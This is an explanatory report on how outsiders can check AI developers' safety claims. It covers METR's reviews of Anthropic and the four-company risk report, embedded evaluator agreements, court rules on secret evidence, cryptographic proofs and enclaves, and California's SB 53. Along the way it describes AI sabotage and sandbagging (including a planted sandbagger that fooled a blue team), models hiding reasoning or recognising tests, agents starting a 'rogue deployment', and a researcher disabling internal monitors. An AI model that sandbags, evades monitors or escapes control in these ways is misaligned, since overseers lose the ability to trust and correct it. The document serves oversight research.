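In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its three general claims about Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

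METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this argument. From 20 August, a small METR team could compare Anthropic's full draft with the version it planned to publish. Anthropic shared a parallel review by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below its danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

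METR could not search for facts it did not know about, so it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or decline to confirm, with reasons. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a relevant ability, and that nobody had seen it sandbag at any point in training. A developer can leave out an awkward fact without lying, but this is harder when an outsider has asked about it in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

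The checklist uncovered one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model under such pressure may learn to leave bad plans out of its reasoning, and Anthropic was relying partly on that reasoning to show that the model had no such plans. Anthropic revised parts of its report.

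METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but the sample is very small. If one in five of the relevant employees knew of something that contradicted the answers, interviewing one employee at random would miss it 80% of the time.

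Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any were material to its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. METR thought they were justified.

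Two of the redactions did affect METR's assessment. One removed an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and the other removed information about the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had removed in both places, so readers could see where they were relying on METR's word. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so it relied on Anthropic for them.

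METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. It thought Opus 4 could have misaligned aims without stating them in its reasoning. It also thought the model might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The final review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, mostly because Anthropic fixed problems in the meantime. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

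METR's agreement relied partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. Both give less reassurance as models improve, so later reviewers will have to rely more on evidence that the public cannot see.

The terms have varied since then. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, however, relied on non-public evidence without reviewing whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. A reader who sees all of these called "independent review" would need to look up the terms of each.

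### Four companies in one report

METR next tried reviewing companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

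METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some of the evidence. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

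In a redaction statement at the top of the report, METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful, but it covers only METR's conclusions. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR says that they removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader who wants to know which of the four monitored its agents worst cannot assume that the missing details are unimportant to that question.

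Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. METR offered this option to persuade companies to join an unprecedented exercise, which is reasonable for a pilot. But readers cannot tell whether an absent company left after a bad private report or never took part.

If a developer can silently leave a review and try again, even a favourable review is weaker evidence. Suppose a review catches a false claim 60% of the time and wrongly faults a true one 10% of the time. A reader who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should raise this to 69% after one favourable review (0.9/1.3). If the developer can make up to three attempts and publish only a favourable result, a false claim will get a favourable review 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A true claim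 will almost always get one. The reader should then raise the probability only to 56%. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer could not easily find three reviewers today.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An editor might make the same cut, but METR doesn't say whether it applied the same standard to equally weak flattering claims. If it didn't, the report leans towards the companies even though every sentence in it is defensible. METR stands by its conclusions and takes no payment for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies provide access and free use of their models.

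### Outsiders with desks at the company

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that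 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) remain off limits. Anthropic said that architectures have a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Architectures are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, but they also bear directly on safety, because the design determines how much a model can think without writing its reasoning down. In the spring, METR used architecture information to conclude that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning silently. If METR wants to check this for a new Anthropic model, Anthropic can still answer its questions, but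 METR would have to trust the answers.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internal activity. The table compares the main terms with those at Anthropic. Anthropic gives METR more access than it gives its other partners.

| Reviewer | What it examines | What the company can withhold | What the reviewer can publish |
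|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it may challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anything outside a narrow scope | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Material it deems infeasible or too risky to share, or a trade secret | Two reports, subject to redactions whose effects it may explain |
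| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Material outside that run and the agreed access | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Any access OpenAI declines to grant | Results on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will test at least one internal-only model during their six-week assessment but are not allowed to publish results about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce will at least report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

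Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can't publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to thezvi. Readers then know that information is missing, which is much better than an omission they can't detect.

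The companies also influence who talks to whom. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the final choice, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news may not be chosen for an interview and is unlikely to want OpenAI told that they approached the team.

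Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the pilots' scopes were very narrow and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

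ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the assessors may see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Outsiders have rarely seen any of this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research's head of research had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

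METR's agreement with Anthropic has stronger terms but the same shortage of people. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and processes established over decades. With employee-level access, the six evaluators also receive as many documents as an employee does, and they have their own tests to run.

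Earlier short visits suggest that even a small team can find real problems. METR's *Updates* records that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a monitor's vulnerabilities makes them easier to exploit, but the public then has to trust that OpenAI fixed them.

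### Secret evidence in court

Courts have dealt with secret evidence for much longer than AI companies have, usually when a government wants to rely on intelligence that it won't show to the other side. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on national security grounds had no effective way to challenge the case against him. The British Parliament responded in 1997 by creating special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret ("closed") evidence and argue on behalf of the person who cannot see it.

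A special advocate argues for releasing more of the closed evidence and then challenges whatever stays closed. The main handicap is that, after seeing this evidence, advocates generally can't discuss the case with the person whose interests they represent without permission. Suppose the closed evidence includes a claim that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask him. In 2011 most serving special advocates told the government that such procedures were inherently unfair and that, in practice, they could not call their own witnesses.

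The European court addressed this handicap in *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about eleven men Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It held that a special advocate could make up for secrecy only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Two of the men were accused of raising money for terrorism. They had seen evidence about the money but none connecting it to terrorism, so they could not challenge that connection. The court ruled in their favour on this point, and in favour of two others who had received little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups. It ruled against men who had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates, even though other evidence stayed secret.

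Four months later, Britain's highest court applied this rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, which concerned control orders, restrictions that could confine a suspect to his home for much of the day. The judges held that the suspect must know the essence of the allegations, however strong the closed evidence appears. Lord Phillips explained that a secret case may rest on a misreading of facts that the suspect could innocently explain. The government then gave up the control orders in two of the cases because it would not disclose more.

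The same reasoning applies to AI reviews, except that a developer uses secret evidence to defend itself, while a government uses it against an outsider. The people who could expose a mistake are therefore customers, former employees, victims and other researchers. A customer who has watched a model break into a server can rebut a secret argument that the model can't do this, but only if the developer has said which version, ability and threshold the argument concerns. OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for gpt-oss even though METR had reviewed its methods. A developer that follows the rule in *AF (No 3)* would publish the claim, the test conditions and the threshold, and keep the exploit or the training recipe secret.

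Special advocates also show why reviewers need to consult others. METR's reviewers could at first discuss Anthropic's material only among a small group, though Anthropic later let them share it with the rest of METR's core staff. Reviewers who cannot ask other experts may miss explanations those experts would have suggested. The problem of who picks the reviewer also applies to special advocates, since the Attorney General, a government minister, appoints them. But special advocates have a duty to act for the excluded person. AI reviewers have no equivalent duty to a particular victim or critic, so nobody reviewing the evidence has the job of making the strongest case against the developer.

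In American criminal cases, a judge can penalize the government for withholding classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can ask the judge to replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. At trial, the judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charges, exclude a witness's testimony or decide the disputed issue against the government.

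A reviewer has no such power but can copy the principle by treating a claim as unproven when the developer withholds the evidence that would settle it. Apollo Research's right to report that a developer refused confirmation comes close, but readers still have to draw the conclusion themselves. Without a penalty, a developer can keep secrets even when it has no good reason to.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold evidence that the Court itself had not read. A B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets, and offered to let the surviving crew testify. The Court upheld the refusal, reasoning that a judge who is satisfied there is a reasonable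 danger to national security should not insist on examining the document, even alone in chambers. The widows then settled with the government.

Half a century later, the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report online. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, including missing heat shields, and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005 because the Air Force's claim could be read as protecting information about the bomber.

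In *Reynolds*, as in an AI audit, the party holding the secret was the one whose conduct was in question. The Air Force may have sincerely believed that the report was sensitive, since an organisation can easily confuse what would harm its mission with what would embarrass it. A redaction statement from someone who had seen only the public version would be no better evidence than the Air Force's affidavit, so a reviewer has to read the passages that the developer removes before vouching for the reasons. METR did so in 2025.

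None of the court cases gives a reviewer a judge's power to order disclosure and decide the outcome. A developer that dislikes the rules of a voluntary review can decline to take part.

### Confirming a discovery and confirming an absence

One claim in the joint announcement about cryptography on 5 December 2026, that the weaknesses exist, suits a trusted reviewer very well. The public could not check it because Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret, but the companies had told the US government, which briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

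A reviewer can confirm a discovery like this fairly easily. A cryptographer who sees the method can work through the mathematics or try it on a test key. One demonstration is enough, even if the developer chose the evidence, because the claim is only that at least one weakness exists. The developer also wants to convince the reviewer, so it has a strong reason to supply its best evidence. A reviewing agency that got the answer wrong would be embarrassed as soon as the details came out.

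In the same announcement, the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US post-quantum standards. These claims are much harder to confirm. The British agency also saw no immediate threat, and its opinion is better informed than most. But to be certain, it would have to know what resources the attack requires, whether anyone else has found it, and whether someone could improve it. To confirm that the newer standards are safe from the method, a cryptographer would have to rule out every variant, including undiscovered ones.

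Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to a developer's claim that it has a real attack, and the same chance to a developer's denial that it has a model that can carry out such attacks. If a reviewer always recognises a real attack and mistakes a fake one for real 1% of the time, the reviewer's confirmation raises the chance that the claim is true to 99%. For the denial, suppose the reviewer sees enough of the company to have a 70% chance of finding such a model if it existed. After a clean review, there is still a 23% chance that the denial is false (0.15/0.65). More skill in cryptography would not help much, because the 30% chance of missing the model comes from models and records that the reviewer never saw.

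METR's Frontier Risk Report concludes that internal agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. METR had the companies' most capable models to test, but a company could have withheld a stronger one. In its checklist for Anthropic, METR addressed part of this problem by asking the company to state that it was withholding nothing essential. A false answer would have been a lie to a named outsider, and employees could have read it. For a stronger check, the reviewer needs records that the developer would find hard to edit, such as a full account of its computing power, and a way to test those records for gaps, such as the tracing of messages at OpenAI.

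## Proving claims about a model without revealing it

A trusted reviewer's statement is only as reliable as the reviewer. Cryptography can replace some of that trust by letting a developer prove certain facts about a secret file to people who never see it. The tools range from a fingerprint that any laptop can compute to a new kind of chip that is still mostly a proposal.

### A fingerprint now, the file later

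A commitment lets a developer publicly fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from the code to the file. The developer publishes the code now and the file later, and anyone can then hash the file and compare the codes. A match shows that the developer has not altered the file since publishing the code.

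Hashing alone does not hide a secret that is easy to guess. If a developer hashed only a whole-number test score between 0 and 100, an outsider could hash all 101 possible scores and see which result matched. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing, and revealing that number when it reveals the score.

Anthropic uses commitments for software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of bugs in widely used software, and 99% of them still had no patch, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them outsiders could not check the claim. Anthropic therefore keeps a public ledger with one hash per finding, 7,349 of them by 2 November 2026, and discloses the rest in stages:

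| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the discovery date, status and severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug |
| If Anthropic withdraws the entry | The hash and date stay, with a note of the withdrawal |

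If a developer could delete withdrawn entries from the ledger, it could hash a hundred contradictory predictions, reveal the one that came true and remove the others. Because the ledger keeps withdrawn entries, readers would see the 99 hashes that the developer never opened.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that an entry existed on a certain day, someone outside the company has to have saved a copy of the ledger.

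A hash also does not show that a finding is real, since a mistaken bug report matches its hash just as well as a correct one. Outside security firms provide that evidence, having confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidate findings its models had produced have no hash.

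Commitments could still help an auditor. A developer that published a hash of every test report before the auditor drew a random sample could not swap a bad report for a better one afterwards. For the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, a hash of each method, published the same day, would let the public check later that the companies had the method at the time.

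### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A commitment proves little until the developer opens it, and few developers will ever open a file of weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove a statement about the committed file while keeping it closed. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. The developer publishes the model's architecture A and a commitment to its weights, Com(W). The auditor sends an input x, and the developer returns an output y with a proof π. The auditor then runs

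Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

which accepts only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce y from x.

The auditor can check this with far less work than running the model, and a simpler example shows how. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that X × Y = Z, where each table has 5,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product takes about 125 billion multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

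X(Yr) = Zr

which takes about 75 million. If the developer got Z wrong, a random r will almost certainly show it. Proof systems for language models combine many checks in this spirit, and the zero-knowledge ones also mask the numbers that the auditor sees.

Until recently, these proofs took too long to be useful. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model, and another, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds per forward pass on a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than it would if the model used all of them. In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026)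 proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. VerInf, a system older than FlashProve, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
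| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models.

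These speeds are good enough for a short test. A multiple-choice test might have 500 questions, each filling FlashProve's 1,024-token window. By the figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one GPU could prove all 500 answers in about 80 minutes. The proofs would take up about 9 GB, and the auditor could check them in under two and a half hours on a 24-thread processor. But AISI's longer hacking tasks involve far longer contexts than either system has handled.

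### What the proof is about

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and on how the software groups requests. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. This is consistent with Solberg's report that FlashProve's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at about 7% of positions in one set of texts. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every token.

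The whole-number version may also be weaker than the original. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Such a gap would help a developer deny a capability. If the proved score is 19% and the danger threshold is 20%, the model that staff use may exceed the threshold. A developer could remove the discrepancy by serving the whole-number version to everyone. Solberg wrote software that does this, but it ran at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format when handling 32 requests at once.

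Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the stand-in. The provider runs its normal model, commits to a record of the computation, and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it fall within rounding error. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

A provider could keep retrying until the samples happened to miss the faked work, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. By default, the design therefore takes 105 samples of each of three kinds of evidence, enough to catch a provider that fakes half of the work. Catching one that fakes a tenth takes 691 of each and about 6.6 times as much proving work. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every reply and pass every time. That may be tolerable for customers worried about being sold a cheaper model, since such substitutions usually affect the whole reply, but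 an adversarial auditor would want the stricter setting. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, but it proves a sample of the model's layers, and it handled a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

A valid proof also does not establish what kind of weights the developer committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that weights requiring trivial computation can pass verification, so a provider could advertise a large architecture, most of which does no useful work. Sandbagging creates a related problem for auditors. A proof of the low score from Cedar, the planted sandbagger that fooled a blue team, would have been valid because its weights really did give those answers.

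### Protecting the auditor's questions

To compute a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to run the model on the auditor's questions, and therefore sees them. If the developer commits to the weights before the questions arrive, it cannot fit that model to the test, but it can train the next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that protecting the evaluator is essential to a good audit and that current methods mostly neglect it. They define the problem in terms of what each side wants to keep private (P) and what it requires from the other (R). An audit has a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

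- P(developer) and R(evaluator), such as the weights or the training data
- P(evaluator) and R(developer), such as the test questions

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for keeping test questions private. A model trained on them can score well without having the general ability, and questions about subjects such as hacking may be dangerous. They link the first concern to OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not on the fully held-out questions. A third reason is that a developer that knows the questions can train a model to fail them. The auditor can hide its real questions in a larger set, but the developer still sees them all.

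A secure enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, can protect both sides at once. An attested audit would go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads the model, runs the test, prints the score and erases everything else.
2. The enclave hashes the program it is running and signs the hash with a key that the chipmaker built in. Engineers call this remote attestation.
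3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and signs the score together with hashes of the weights and the questions.

The agreed program has to print very little, because an auditor could otherwise design a test that copies out the weights. A score out of 500 contains about nine bits. The hashes let the developer prove later that a released model is the one that was tested, and let the auditor prove which questions it used.

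*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support remote attestation. Attestation also takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, which builds confidential-computing services, found that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all.

An enclave requires both sides to trust the hardware. As Song points out, it shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. Nvidia's attestation also does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

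Physical access is the greater worry, since the developer may own the building that houses the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including in some cases the keys that sign attestations. With an attestation key, a cheating developer could run any program and sign the result as though an enclave had produced it. Having a neutral party host the server would remove the developer's easiest opportunity for this attack, but the developer would then have to let its weights leave the building, even if encrypted.

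### Chips that record what they ran

An enclave can be used to attest to one test, but the developer can still train or run another model on a different machine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting a second, tamper-resistant processor on every AI chip. This "guarantee processor" could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done, and could disable the chip if someone tried to open it. An auditor could then add up the chip-hours in a developer's signed records and ask about any that its declared models did not account for.

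Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security features would be good enough. Chipmakers hurry new products to market, and their customers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. For rival governments, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one from each side, that would have to agree. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a powerful model, and the sample would miss that chip 99.9% of the time.

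Cryptographic proofs of training are an alternative that needs no special chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a single 512-token challenge takes 16 to 131 seconds on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier training runs process trillions of tokens, so hardware records look more practical at that scale, if anyone builds them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a training pause are not ready to deploy.

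### Model M scored below 20% on test T

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a set of 500 hacking questions. The table shows which doubts each tool would settle.

| Doubt | Commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Recording chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did M really get that score? | Only if the developer opens the files | Yes, for the version proved | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes, if the chip is sound |
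| Did the developer fit M to T? | No, if M's hash came before T | No, if M's hash came before T | No, if M's hash came before T | Only if the records cover training |
| Do staff use M? | Unsettled | Settled for replies with a proof | Settled for attested sessions | Settled on recorded chips |
| Does T bring out M's full ability? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the auditor can try harder | Unsettled |
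| Is there another, undeclared model? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Settled only if the chips cover all relevant hardware |

For a public product, customers can help check whether the developer is using M. If the developer sent 5% of requests to a different model, demanding proofs for 60 randomly chosen replies would expose the substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60), provided that the developer normally serves the version of M for which it can produce proofs. With internal deployment, only staff receive the replies, so the auditor would need a complete log of them. Otherwise, the developer could choose which replies to prove.

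A zero-knowledge proof does not make elicitation easier, since it can validly prove a low score that resulted from a poor prompt. An enclave could help if the agreed program let the auditor vary the prompts, give the model more tokens or train it further without seeing the weights. The best score would still be only a lower bound on the model's capability.

No calculation on M can reveal another model. Recording chips could, but only if they covered every machine capable of training or running it. If they covered 95% of a developer's million chips, the remaining 50,000 would be more than enough to run a secret model. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing would escape the system, but expect it to govern the most powerful models anyway because those need so many chips to train. That reasoning is weaker for a model that the developer has already trained, or has made by training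 a declared one a little further. Aarne and Petrie themselves say that a few compromised chips would be enough to break a rule on further training.

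## Laws, courts and insiders that force disclosure

Embedded evaluators, redaction statements and cryptographic proofs all require the developer's cooperation. A company that wants to keep a system secret has no reason to cooperate, and it can let reviewers examine its other models without revealing the secret one. An auditor who counts the company's chips from outside may suspect that the system exists but cannot make the company confirm it. Confirmation then depends on reporting laws, lawsuits or employees who decide to talk.

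### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of frontier AI models. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Operations spent on later fine-tuning count towards the total, so a developer can't escape the law by training a declared frontier model a little further and treating the result as a new model.

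| Duty | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (large developers) | In general terms: the framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | The public, with redactions |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | No, only when the developer makes the model available to others | The public, with redactions |
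| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, if the event meets the definition | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |

The confidential summary comes closest to a declaration of internal systems, but it has to cover only the assessments the developer has made and does not have to list the developer's models. The office must restrict these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law, to staff with a specific need to know. Officials can therefore learn things that outside critics cannot, but the act gives them no power to inspect the company or test a model.

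A developer may redact the documents it publishes as needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. There is no outside check before publication like the one METR did on Anthropic's redactions. The developer must keep the full version for five years, so the removed passages will still exist if the attorney general sues in that time.

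SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. In Grossman's apple market, a ban on lying made a duty to disclose unnecessary, but only because buyers knew that the seller had counted the apples. Under SB 53, a developer that says nothing about a secret model has made no statement for the ban to cover. Even a false denial that the model exists might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

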